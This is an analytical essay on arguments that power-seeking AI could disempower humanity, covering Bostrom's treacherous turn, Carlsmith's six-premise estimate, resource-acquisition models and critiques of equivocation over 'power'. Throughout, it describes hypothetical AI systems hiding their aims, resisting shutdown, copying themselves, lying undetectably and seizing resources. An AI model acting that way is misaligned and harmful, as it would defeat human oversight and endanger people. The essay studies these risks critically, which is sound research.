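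In one of his examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it gives helpful answers and earns money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. If it can't yet resist everyone who would object, it keeps the idea to itself until it can.

The treacherous turn is a reply to the objection that a system could preserve itself by hiding instead of subduing humans. The system might hide first and subdue them later. The grid system could supply both towns for ten years while it prepared to lock the engineers out. This reply only helps if the system will eventually be strong enough to subdue humans and will still gain by doing so, so it depends heavily on a future decisive advantage.

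It also makes the argument hard to test. If systems with bad goals would behave the same way, good behaviour is not evidence of good goals. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, no amount of testing could then rule out a later turn, and people might already have built a dangerous system without knowing it. The blog suggests that a lot of reassuring evidence should still make a turn much less likely, but finds no such qualification in Bostrom's chapter.

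### A model of an agent that takes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to give the resource argument a mathematical basis in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They wanted to answer critics who expected powerful systems to trade with humans, or to leave them alone because the universe has plenty of resources for everyone.

The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and the agent's current resources limit what it can do next. Resources include matter, energy, machines and techniques. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total score.

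An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. Suppose humans live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and the agent has a way of gathering resources there that replaces whatever it uses up. Suppose also that these resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best plan then includes gathering resources in the human region. A plan that gathers nothing there cannot be best, because the agent could add the gathering and raise its score elsewhere without losing anything it cares about.

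The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the human region. Suppose the agent can score at most 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If its scores for the human region vary by no more than 20, it will still gather resources there, because it gains 30 and can lose at most 20. If they vary by 50, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then work through a toy example in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may give some regions more weight than others. If the human region has no weight, the agent burns all of the bits there, or all but one, as long as enough 0s remain elsewhere for it to turn into 1s. If the human region has some weight, the agent still burns nearly all of the 0s there or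 turns them into 1s. So for humans to be safe, the agent has to care about their region in roughly the way they do, not just give it some weight.

The theorem relies mainly on the assumption that the agent is indifferent to what happens to people. Such an agent will interfere with them for even a small gain elsewhere. Because the theorem assumes indifference, it can't show that AI systems will be indifferent, which is much of what critics dispute.

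The model also assumes that gathering resources yields at least as much as it uses. Human resistance could make this false, but the model treats humans only as part of the environment, whose reactions the agent can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be the agent's easiest option when it is not much stronger than humanity as a whole. To argue that an agent would go beyond trade, they rely on Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage.

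They think stripping the Earth would very likely be worthwhile for an agent with that advantage. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living things store about 100 million joules of chemical energy per square metre on average. Even if the agent could find far more energy in space, it would leave this energy behind only if collecting it took more resources than the energy was worth.

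The theorem doesn't establish how much the agent will take. A single solar panel in the human region could satisfy the theorem. The agent in the toy example takes almost all the region's resources because it always has another 0 to change, which takes energy. This endless need for energy is part of the example's design, so the example can't show that real systems would have one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits of their model. Its agent finds the best possible plan, which no real system could do, so the model may be a poor guide to which plans a more limited system would find. The agent also stands outside its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. The model therefore supports the resource argument much better than the self-preservation one.

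### Whether a list of drives is weak

Each drive looks like a weak route to disempowerment once its premises are written out. But a system could have several drives at once, and one could supply what another lacked. Suppose a system takes farmland for solar panels. Far more people now have a reason to switch it off, because they depended on that land. Self-preservation gives the system a reason to subdue them rather than just take the land, and better technology makes it more likely to win. Goal integrity gives it a reason to stop anyone from later changing its goals so that it would give the land back.

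The drives also don't all have to be real, since evidence against one doesn't necessarily count against the rest. If Salib is right about self-improvement, for instance, a system might still take land for solar panels, though it would probably be less capable.

Having several routes raises the probability of disempowerment, but perhaps not by much, because most of the doubt may be about a premise that the routes share. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems will ever be able to overpower humanity. If they can, suppose self-preservation and resource acquisition each have a 90 per cent chance of leading them to do it. Each route then has a probability of 9 per cent. Both fail if AI systems can't overpower humanity, so the chance of disempowerment by at least one of them can't exceed 10 per cent. If the routes are independent once AI systems have the ability, the combined chance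 is 9.9 per cent, so the second drive adds only 0.9 percentage points. If the routes shared no premise and were entirely independent, the combined chance would be about 17 per cent.

A general premise about power could cover routes that nobody thought to list, but it may be less useful for predicting what a system will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for many different goals has some truth but may have limited value for prediction. The resource argument is more specific. It implies that the danger depends on whether a system's goal can ever be satisfied, whether the system values the people whose resources it could use, and whether it could take those resources by force. Engineers could try to give the grid system a goal that stops rewarding extra electricity once both towns have enough. They would have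 less idea where to begin if they knew only that the system might seek power.

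## What the power premise needs before it reaches disempowerment

A premise about power in general may give engineers little guidance, but Carlsmith chose it because people are much less likely to correct a fault in time if the system is seeking power. In the electrical-grid example, the system that favours town A can black out town B during storms, but it controls only the grid, and the blackouts end when engineers replace it. If it hacks into other computers, it gains abilities its designers never gave it and can use them outside the grid. If it resists removal, engineers who find the fault may still be unable to fix it.

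This reasoning is weaker for systems that start with a lot of power. A system that controlled a country's nuclear weapons could kill millions of people because of a fault in its objectives, without trying to gain more power or keep what it had. Carlsmith claims only that power-seeking is the most salient route to catastrophe, so one such example doesn't refute him. But his case for concentrating on power-seeking still depends partly on how much power people have already given AI systems.

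### The drives as kinds of power

The five drives all count as power on Carlsmith's definition because each one protects or increases a system's ability to achieve its goals. A system that stays in operation keeps that ability, and one that protects its goals from change keeps using the ability to pursue them. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources all increase the ability.

He extends the list to include other agents with similar goals, such as copies or later versions of the system. This adds a case that the self-preservation argument doesn't cover. In Bostrom's example, an AI lets its programmers replace it because its successor will carry on the work. That AI isn't protecting itself, but it could still be seeking power for its successor.

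The word also covers behaviour that fits none of the five drives neatly. An AI system might make people more dependent on it, weaken the institutions that could restrain it, or take things away from its rivals. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to shut themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. They had no obvious use for it themselves, but they gained by keeping it from the seekers.

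The experiment shows that agents can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. It is weaker evidence about advanced systems, because the game was very simple and nobody tried to discourage the behaviour. It is also unclear how much the agents were planning.

Misaligned power-seeking is a broad category that inevitably includes some harmless cases. Carlsmith mentions a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows instructions. He accepts that not all misaligned power-seeking is worrying, and he doesn't try to narrow the category. A premise that AI systems will seek power could therefore be true because of behaviour that threatens almost nobody.

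### Whether a misaligned system would seek power

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence applies to systems that make plans and understand what power could do for them. He argues that if such a system pursues goals its designers didn't intend, people should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways too, in at least some of the circumstances it could physically meet. This doesn't establish that it will do so in the circumstances it actually meets. The grid system, for example, might take over a neighbouring country's grid only if somebody gave it the passwords, which may never happen. Humans lose power only through what systems actually do, so the argument also needs the premise that some systems will meet circumstances in which they seek power in unintended ways.

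One objection is that most people can plan strategically, yet few try to gain great power. Carlsmith replies that their situation explains much of this. Most people don't devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the effort is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This is a good reply, but it makes power-seeking depend on opportunity, so anyone who accepts it can't predict from a system's goals alone that it will seek power.

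Another objection is that humans seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and AI systems won't share that history. This doesn't answer the argument that power is useful to an agent wherever its goals came from. But Carlsmith takes seriously the stronger objection that developers may be able to train the tendency away. They have strong reason to try, and no one was trying to remove it from humans as they evolved.

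He describes two ways a grid system could plan strategically for town A and still not seek power. It might never consider plans that involve gaining power, or it might consider them and reject them because they score badly by its own standards. He suspects it would be hard to produce a system that never considers such plans. It would have to understand the effects of power well enough to plan around them, yet consistently overlook how useful power would be to itself. People seldom think about committing murder, but he thinks the main reason is that murder hardly ever serves their aims, partly because they value not killing. A sociopath in a violent and lawless place would probably think about it more often.

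Carlsmith calls the connection between misalignment and power-seeking an empirical claim, and says it is one of the points where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. "Planning" and "strategic awareness" can have weak or strong meanings, and the prediction that a system will seek power when that would help it may hold only for the strong meanings.

### The six premises and their probabilities

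Carlsmith's full argument is about what he calls APS systems. These have *advanced* capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out *plans*, and they are *strategically aware*, so they consider what gaining power over people would do when they plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans ahead but isn't an APS system, because it has no model of anything beyond the board.

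The table below lists his six premises and the probability he gave each in 2021. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true. The short labels come from Thorstad.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: by 2070, people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
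| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost their power | 40% | 5.4% |
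| Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He puts 80 per cent on there being incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness, mainly because these properties are useful. He counts an incentive even if nobody wants the properties for their own sake, just as people would have an incentive to make flammable tables if flammable wood were the only cheap material for them. The other 20 per cent is for the possibility that collections of specialised systems will perform most tasks instead.

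He gives alignment difficulty a probability of only 40 per cent because developers will test for power-seeking and train against it, which may largely prevent it. But a system might hide its aims, or be so profitable that people deploy it despite their doubts. If people are tempted to deploy such systems, he thinks damage of around a trillion dollars is more likely than not, because some developers will be careless and their competitors will feel pressure to keep up.

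These numbers are all unstable. When Carlsmith put low and high estimates into the calculation, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Thorstad points out that the usefulness of power supports two rows of the table. It is the reason for expecting misaligned systems to seek power, and also for expecting alignment to be difficult, since it is hard to find useful goals that power would not serve. A reader who doubts instrumental convergence should therefore lower the numbers in both rows. Halving both would cut the total from 5.1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

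The argument needs more than one step to get from power-seeking to disempowerment. Suppose that people can build APS systems, that they have strong incentives to do so, and that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Carlsmith then gives a 65 per cent chance that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power. Even after that damage, he thinks humans are more likely than not to keep their power, with a 40 per cent chance of disempowerment. Given the three premises, the overall chance of disempowerment is therefore 26 per cent (0.65 × 0.40).

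### Later versions and other estimates

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Expecting APS systems sooner can't fully explain the increase. If his other 2021 figures stayed the same, certainty that people will be able to build these systems by 2070 would raise the total only to 7.9 per cent.

The premises have hardly changed. Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023) announced an edition, written for an academic collection, that was less than half as long as the original. In the shorter edition's conclusion, Carlsmith again put the risk above 10 per cent and thought it more likely than not that powerful AI agents would become feasible in his lifetime. Thorstad, who takes the argument from the 2025 text, gives the same six premises in the same order.

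Other people have put their own numbers into the argument. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah reported that he had reached 3 per cent before looking at Carlsmith's figures. He then decided he had set the power-seeking premise too low and moved to about 4 per cent. He attributed the remaining gap with Carlsmith's estimate to his own greater optimism about possible remedies, but thought it tiny compared with everyone's uncertainty. The newsletter also summarised a response by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who disagreed with Carlsmith's report on several points. For example, he expected advanced AI much sooner.

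People can agree on the overall probability of disempowerment but disagree about the steps leading to it. Two people could both arrive at 4 per cent even though one thinks AI systems will rarely seek power and the other thinks they often will but humans will usually stop them. Better evidence about AI goals would matter much more to the first person than to the second.

### From seeking power to keeping it

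Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power and prevent it from succeeding. This may be easy, as when a laboratory finds that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. Correction is much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

The trillion dollars of damage in his power-seeking premise is large, but it is far from the end of human control. It is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he quotes an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Humanity has absorbed losses on this scale without losing power to anyone. To disempower humanity, the AI systems would have to gain power faster than people could take it back.

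An AI that is better than any individual human at some tasks might still be unable to disempower humanity. Human organisations can do much more than any of their members alone, and they have their own technology. A system seeking to become more capable might need huge amounts of computing power, and factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars. It could try to work in secret, but large laboratories and factories are hard to hide. Even if it were a brilliant hacker by today's standards, it might fail against the defences in place by then.

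It would also have advantages. Copies of one system might coordinate much better than groups of people. Automated factories and vehicles would be easier to take over than ones that need human workers, and a system could pay, persuade or threaten people to do the rest. Carlsmith offers these as illustrations rather than predictions, and concludes that getting from seeking power to keeping it is "non-trivial".

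Whether a misaligned system could take over also depends on what opposes it. Humans will probably have AI systems to help them detect and resist misaligned ones. Misaligned systems may also get in one another's way, though they may cooperate instead. The same system might therefore be able to take over if there are few other capable systems, but not if there are many.

People may also get warnings. Weak systems are easier to correct than strong ones and worse at predicting what they can get away with. If misaligned power-seeking is a real problem, Carlsmith thinks people will plausibly see cases of it in fairly weak systems. These cases, which he calls *warning shots*, would give researchers time to work on the problem and governments a reason to act.

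He gives several reasons not to rely on warnings. Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick repair might only hide it. For example, if developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it might learn to tell only the lies they won't catch. More capable systems will be better at avoiding detection, so warnings could become rarer just as the danger grows. People might then conclude that they had fixed the fault. Some companies and governments might also press on despite the warnings, because they think the risk is small or the rewards justify it.

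Carlsmith's historical examples are mixed. Nuclear accidents helped to turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. An AI failure would be more like a nuclear accident if it were sudden and easy to trace to a particular system, and more like climate change if the damage built up slowly while the people responsible kept making money. Carlsmith notes that AI failures might well be more immediate and easier to trace than the harm from emissions, which is some reason to expect a stronger response.

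The response could still come too late if AI capabilities were increasing very quickly. It could also fail if safe systems were more expensive or less capable than risky ones, because cautious developers would lose ground to reckless ones. And some systems might behave well for years after deployment, until a crisis caused by other systems made misbehaving worthwhile. These possibilities explain why his figure for disempowerment is as high as 40 per cent, though he reached it by judging how they balance rather than deriving it from them.

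### When seeking power is worth the risk

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that people often leave instrumental convergence too vague, and that he had done so himself. Showing that a system has *some* reason to seek power isn't enough to predict that it will. The prediction also has to take into account the system's other reasons and options.

The essay sets out conditions for the kind of power-seeking that would matter most. The system's plans must control its behaviour, and it must stick to them. It must care about the results of its actions far enough ahead for power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to steal computing power, however much it would help. Finally, seeking power must be the system's best choice overall. Carlsmith thinks useful AI agents will meet most of these conditions by default, but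 he is much less sure about the last one.

He treats this as a comparison between the best plan that involves seizing power and the best plan that doesn't. The comparison depends on the chance of success, how much the system wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it behaved.

His example is an employee who could steal from her company by hacking into its payment system. To put invented numbers on it, suppose she values her present position at 50, the stolen money at 100, getting caught at −200 and the dishonesty itself at −20. If she has a 90 per cent chance of getting away with it, stealing is worth 50 to her (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 20), the same as staying honest. If her chance is lower, she does better by staying honest, even though the money would be useful to her.

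Carlsmith thinks older arguments avoided this difficulty by imagining a system with such a large advantage that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. The risk of failure then hardly matters, and the system can choose a method it doesn't mind using. If the employee were certain to succeed and could do it without dishonesty, money worth 51 to her would be enough. Similarly, a slight preference for ruling the world would be enough for a system in that position.

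An overwhelming advantage supports the argument in two ways, because it makes an AI system more likely to try to take power and more likely to succeed. The 2021 report deliberately didn't assume that any system would get so far ahead. Its argument therefore covers more possible futures, but in many of them an AI system would have good reasons not to try. Bostrom's resource argument depends heavily on the same advantage, so replacing resources with power doesn't remove the need for it. For people who reject the assumption that a system will gain such an advantage, the change only adds the question of whether weaker systems would find the attempt worthwhile.

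The 2025 essay says a single dominant system is plausible, though not obvious, if capabilities rise extremely fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help guard against it. But Carlsmith also points out that people who relied on some powerful AI systems to restrain others would be in serious trouble if the systems joined forces, or if each, for its own reasons, stopped taking orders.

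### The premises at the same level of detail

The resource argument in the previous section took seven premises to reach disempowerment, not counting the assumptions that both kinds of argument share. Leaving the same assumptions out of the power argument gives something like this:

1. More power would help an AI system achieve its goal.
2. Seeking power is the system's best choice, taking into account everything it cares about and the risk of failure.
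3. The system meets circumstances in which it can act on that choice.
4. The power it gains comes at the expense of humans.
5. People fail to detect and stop it in time, even with the help of other AI systems.
6. The loss of power spreads to nearly all humans.
7. Humans never regain their power.
8. Therefore, nearly all humans permanently lose their influence over civilisation to AI systems.

This list also has seven premises, but that proves little because anyone could split or merge some of them. More importantly, many of them have close counterparts in the resource argument. Both arguments require that the system have no sufficient reason to hold back and that the loss be worldwide and permanent. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise looks like one step because it covers most of the last four premises in a single sentence, using words such as "permanently" and "all" for what this list states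 as separate premises.

Because a system could gain power in many ways, the power argument doesn't need the premises that humans depend on some particular resource and that the system's desire for it never runs out. But it needs another premise, that the system's gain is a loss for humans, which the word "power" makes easy to overlook.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI systems will seek power, and that this leads to disempowerment in 10 per cent of cases. Suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that they will gather resources on a large scale, and that this leads to disempowerment in 20 per cent of cases. Each argument then gives a 6 per cent chance of disempowerment, because the premise about power is twice as likely to be true but disempowerment is half as likely to follow from it.

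If gathering resources is one kind of power-seeking, the match between the two arguments' numbers is not a coincidence. For example, AI systems might seek power in 60 of 100 equally likely futures. In 30 of those 60 they gather resources on a large scale, and in the other 30 they do only milder things, such as hiding a backup copy. If six of the resource futures end in disempowerment and none of the milder ones do, both arguments cover the same six futures. The power argument only starts from a larger group, which includes the 30 milder futures.

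If three of the milder futures also ended in disempowerment, the power argument would give 9 per cent and the resource argument would still give 6. The power argument would then be better, because it would include a route that the resource argument left out. But anyone could add hidden copies to the list of drives as another route and also get 9 per cent, because grouping the routes differently doesn't change how many futures end in disempowerment.

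A broad premise can still be useful to someone who has good evidence that AI systems will seek power but doesn't know what kind. But it would be a mistake to combine the broad premise's higher probability with the narrow premise's higher rate of disempowerment. In the original example, this would give 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.2), twice the true figure. The mistake is easy to make if one supports the premise with mild cases, such as a system that hides a copy of itself, and then reasons about the consequences as if every case were an attempt to take over the world.

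### How many steps to count

Carlsmith warns that when an argument has very few premises, readers can miss how many separate things have to be true. He also discusses the opposite worry, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that dividing an argument into many steps and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely.

People may be reluctant, for instance, to give any premise more than 90 per cent. Six premises at 90 per cent each multiply to 53 per cent, and twelve to 28 per cent, even if every premise is in fact nearly certain. People may also forget that each probability should assume the earlier premises are true. If two premises each seem 50 per cent likely on their own, but the second would be 80 per cent likely if the first were true, the probability of both is 40 per cent, not the 25 per cent they would get by multiplying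 50 by 50.

The conclusion can also be true if one of the premises is false. For example, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower limit and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

He meant his three-premise version as a partial check. He again gave a 65 per cent chance that people would be able to build APS systems. He gave 35 per cent to alignment being difficult, without assuming strong incentives, and 20 per cent to the systems then disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6 per cent, close to the 5.1 per cent from six premises. He also reversed the premises to estimate the chance that humanity would avoid this outcome, and got about 95 per cent.

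The short version has half as many premises but gives almost the same risk estimate, because its last premise covers what the longer version splits into three. Carlsmith tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions, so the match isn't independent evidence for the estimate. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He thought expanding the argument into many more premises might be just as valuable.

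### Dung's version

Leonard Dung's argument is shorter in another way. It has four main premises: by 2100, people will be able to build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity; if they can build them, they will; some of these systems will be misaligned; and the misaligned ones will try to disempower humanity. Dung adds that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, it will succeed.

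Dung's argument has no separate premise for correction, so its last step depends on what "capable" means. A footballer who is capable of scoring a penalty may still miss. If "capable" has this ordinary sense, AI systems could try to disempower humanity and fail because people caught them or other systems blocked them. If it means that a system would definitely succeed if it tried, the last step holds, but the possibility premise becomes much harder to support, because it then has to cover the detection, resistance and rivalry that Carlsmith puts into his disempowerment premise.

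Dung and Carlsmith also use "misaligned" differently. As Thorstad quotes him, Dung counts a model as misaligned if its goals, values or objectives don't match the ones its designers want it to have, whereas Carlsmith requires unintended behaviour that results from such a mismatch. A system whose goals were slightly wrong but never affected what it did would be misaligned only by Dung's definition. That definition makes it easier for him to show that people will build misaligned systems, but harder to show that those systems will try to disempower anyone.

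## Whether the conclusion follows or is built into the meaning of power

The quick step from AI power-seeking to human disempowerment relies on the thought that if one side gains power, the other side loses it. Written out, the argument has three lines:

1. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. Therefore, humans will lose power.

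The first line helps the argument by assuming that the systems gain power and don't merely seek it. The argument still has a small gap, because those who lose power might not be human. Bales mentions animals and aliens, but thinks humans would probably be among the losers if AI systems gained power widely at the expense of others. A more serious problem is that "power" has more than one meaning.

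### Substituting each meaning

"Power" can mean power-to, the capacity to do or achieve things, or power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. One test of the argument is to replace "power" with the same one of these meanings in every line, then check whether both premises are still believable.

If power means power-to, the first line is plausible. Money, computing capacity and energy help with many goals, so capable systems with goals will often try to get them. But the second line is false. In one of Bales's examples, a researcher develops a cure for cancer and becomes rich. She can do more than before, and so can the patients she cures.

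If "power" means power over humans, the second line is close to true. It needs the word "illegitimate", because a good basketball coach has power over the players without disempowering them. But the first line then becomes the claim that AI systems will gain illegitimate power over humans, and the usefulness of money and computing doesn't show that. Anyone who doubted the conclusion would want proof of this premise.

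| Meaning of "power" | "AI systems will gain power" | "If one party gains power, another loses it" |
|---|---|---|
| Power-to in both lines | Plausible | False |
| Illegitimate power over humans in both lines | Needs proof | True |
| Power-to in the first line, illegitimate power-over in the second | Plausible | True, but the conclusion doesn't follow |

Bales concludes that the simple argument is invalid and seems to work only because "power" changes meaning from one step to the next. This mistake, called equivocation, is easy to miss here because the two meanings are close and powerful people often have both kinds of power. Bales points out that Carlsmith's definition of power describes power-to.

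Levinstein and Rushing made a similar complaint a year earlier in *Robustness and Resource Control* (2023). They distinguish three kinds of power. *Resource control*, the kind that threatens humans, is control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. *Goal-robust* power is being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens. A traveller who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down has more of it than one who can't. *Goal-agnostic* power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, and observers use it to make predictions when they don't know what an agent wants.

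Levinstein and Rushing think that an AI with distant goals will predictably seek goal-robust power, but that such power might not involve controlling resources. Being President of the United States gives someone enormous control over resources, but it would get in the way of a career in professional baseball. An AI with the goal of calculating the digits of pi might seize chip factories, but it might do better by supporting a healthy economy that kept making and improving chips.

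They also describe cases in which seizing control would be the best plan, for example if the AI saw humans as a real threat to its survival or needed huge amounts of a material that people need too. They estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. The figure is a personal judgement, but it shows that someone can reject the quick argument and still think the danger is considerable.

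A defender of the quick argument could point out that if an AI system becomes able to keep running whatever its operators do, the operators lose the ability to switch it off. In that case, the system's gain in power-to is itself a loss of human power over the system. But losing control of a system means losing control of civilisation only if the system already runs much of civilisation. Engineers who lose control of an electrical grid, for example, keep their votes, their savings and their influence over everything else.

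Carlsmith doesn't make the quick argument, because he has a separate premise for disempowerment. But in the summary of his 2021 report, the power-seeking premise is that some systems will seek "power over humans", which is the version Thorstad quotes. In the main text, it is that they will seek power "in unintended and high-impact ways". The usefulness of power-to supports the main text's wording much better than the summary's.

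### What is true by definition

Carlsmith writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". He also writes that instrumental convergence is "an empirical claim", meaning that evidence could show it to be false. These statements are consistent because they are about different things.

If "medicine" means whatever makes sick people better, then medicine makes sick people better by definition. But we need evidence to show that a particular pill is medicine, and more evidence to show that a patient will take it, or would steal it if the chemist refused to sell it. Similarly, power helps agents achieve their goals because anything that didn't help wouldn't count as power. But only evidence can show that money or computing capacity is power in this sense, or that an AI system will seek it in ways its designers did not intend.

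The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because Carlsmith admits that he tried to build part of the prediction into his definitions. According to the prediction, we should by default expect a system to seek power if it is pursuing a problematic objective, power would promote that objective in its situation, and its model of the world lets it recognise this.

Under Carlsmith's definitions, a system counts as planning only if it comes close enough to choosing actions for their expected results that people can predict its behaviour on that basis. A system that is also strategically aware already largely fits the prediction about power-seeking. It doesn't fit completely, because Carlsmith allows for a grid system that plans well but never considers plans for gaining power.

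A prediction can still be useful when it is built into a definition. If a doctor defines contagious patients as those who can infect other people, then it is trivial that contagious patients can infect others, but the doctor still has to find out which patients are contagious. In the same way, Carlsmith's definitions make it easier to predict what planning, strategically aware systems will do, but harder to show that people will build such systems. For instance, a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as planning in his sense unless it uses plans to choose its own actions.

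Carlsmith himself warns against using a loose definition of planning systems to show that people will build them and a strict one to predict what they will do. This would be the same mistake as changing the meaning of "power" between steps of the argument.

Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument without the two terms. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain kind of result in many complicated situations. If people should expect it to do so again in a new situation where only seeking power would work, they should expect it to seek power. Nothing in this version is true by definition, but it depends on the behaviour carrying over to the new situation. He accepts that this is less likely if developers have trained the system to get its results without any power-seeking they could observe.

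### A test for begging the question

The premises of any valid argument together guarantee its conclusion, so this alone can't be a fault. A shopper who adds up ten receipts gets a total that the receipts already determined, but she could read each receipt without knowing the total. If one receipt were missing and she calculated its amount by subtracting the other nine from a guessed total, she couldn't then use all ten amounts to prove that the guess was right.

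A practical test for a premise about AI is whether someone unsure about disempowerment could have separate grounds for accepting it. "AI systems will seek power-to" passes, because the usefulness of money and computing, or the hide-and-seek agents that learned to lock away a ramp, could persuade someone who has no opinion about humanity's future. "AI systems will take power from nearly all humans" fails if nothing else supports it, because anyone unsure about the conclusion would be equally unsure about the premise.

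Dung's premise that misaligned AI systems will try to disempower humanity is a harder case because it mentions disempowerment. But trying is different from succeeding, and he supports the premise separately by arguing that disempowering humanity would be useful for many misaligned goals. A reader could accept the premise for systems strong enough to disempower humanity easily and still doubt that anyone will build them. So the premise doesn't assume the conclusion, though explaining why disempowering humanity would be so useful requires many of the premises that the quick argument left out.

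Carlsmith's power-seeking premise also doesn't have disempowerment built into its meaning. He gives disempowerment a 40 per cent probability assuming the premise is true, so someone can evidently accept the premise and still think the conclusion more likely false than true.

Carlsmith's disempowerment premise is different. His own conclusion is existential catastrophe, so disempowerment is a step along the way. But the comparison with the drives requires an argument that ends at disempowerment, and in that argument this premise is the conclusion. Including it makes the argument valid but gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion. The reasons are in his discussion of how systems might gain power and how people might stop them, so a fair count has to include the premises that discussion relies on.

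### Two valid versions

Bales assumes that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power-to, and asks what else would have to be true for humans to lose power. He finds two kinds of answer. The systems might use their capacities to control people, or they might deprive people of power as a side effect of pursuing something else.

He doesn't claim that his conditions would guarantee disempowerment, or that all of them are necessary. To make the arguments valid, each needs a final premise connecting the conditions to the conclusion. The argument from control is:

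1. AI systems seek and gain great power-to.
2. Controlling humans would serve their goals, because human work is useful to them or free humans are a threat.
3. They are strong enough to control nearly all humans, but not so strong that human work and human threats no longer matter to them.
4. Force serves their goals better than trade or other peaceful cooperation.
5. Their goals are broad enough in time and scale that they benefit from directing civilisation for good.
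6. If all this is true, the systems take control of civilisation and humans never regain their influence.
7. Therefore, nearly all humans permanently lose their influence over civilisation to AI systems.

The argument from side effects is:

1. AI systems seek and gain great power-to.
2. Their goals are broad enough that they keep benefiting from more of it.
3. Gaining or using this power takes away what nearly all humans need to have influence.
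4. The systems don't care about humans enough, or fear them enough, to leave them what they need.
5. If all this is true, the systems go ahead and humans never recover what they lose.
6. Therefore, nearly all humans permanently lose their influence over civilisation to AI systems.

The conditional premise in each list mentions the conclusion but doesn't beg the question. Someone who thinks AI systems will have modest goals, for example, could accept both conditionals and still expect humans to keep their power.

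### Useful or threatening humans

An AI system might seek control over people so that they work for it. A system that exists only on computers can't repair a power station by itself, so it may need people who can. It might also seek control to stop people from switching it off or building a rival.

Both reasons are plausible for systems that depend on human infrastructure, but neither shows how much control the systems would seek. The systems could pay people to work for them, and the wages might leave people better off. Bales points out that removing the threat might only require keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. If AI systems employed many people and stopped them from making certain weapons, the world would be different, but people might still choose their governments and decide what sort of society to live in.

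The case for more control is stronger if the systems aim to achieve their goals as fully as possible. They might then have reason to get as much work from people as people can do, and to remove even a slight chance of interference.

### Neither too weak nor too strong

The argument from control works only for systems of intermediate strength, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Weak systems can't control humanity, and very strong ones may have no reason to, because they can do every job better than people can and people pose no threat to them.

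If AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly, systems will pass through this range. A system with uneven abilities could also fall within it, for example if it were superb at hacking and military planning but still needed people to do its building work.

But the range might not exist, because any system able to dominate humanity might also be able to build its own workers and defences. Or it might be so narrow that systems pass through it quickly. Bales suggests that humans could then lose their power for a while and afterwards be left alone. That would not be disempowerment in the sense of a permanent loss. If there were many systems, the strongest might decide what happened to humans, even though weaker ones had more reason to control them.

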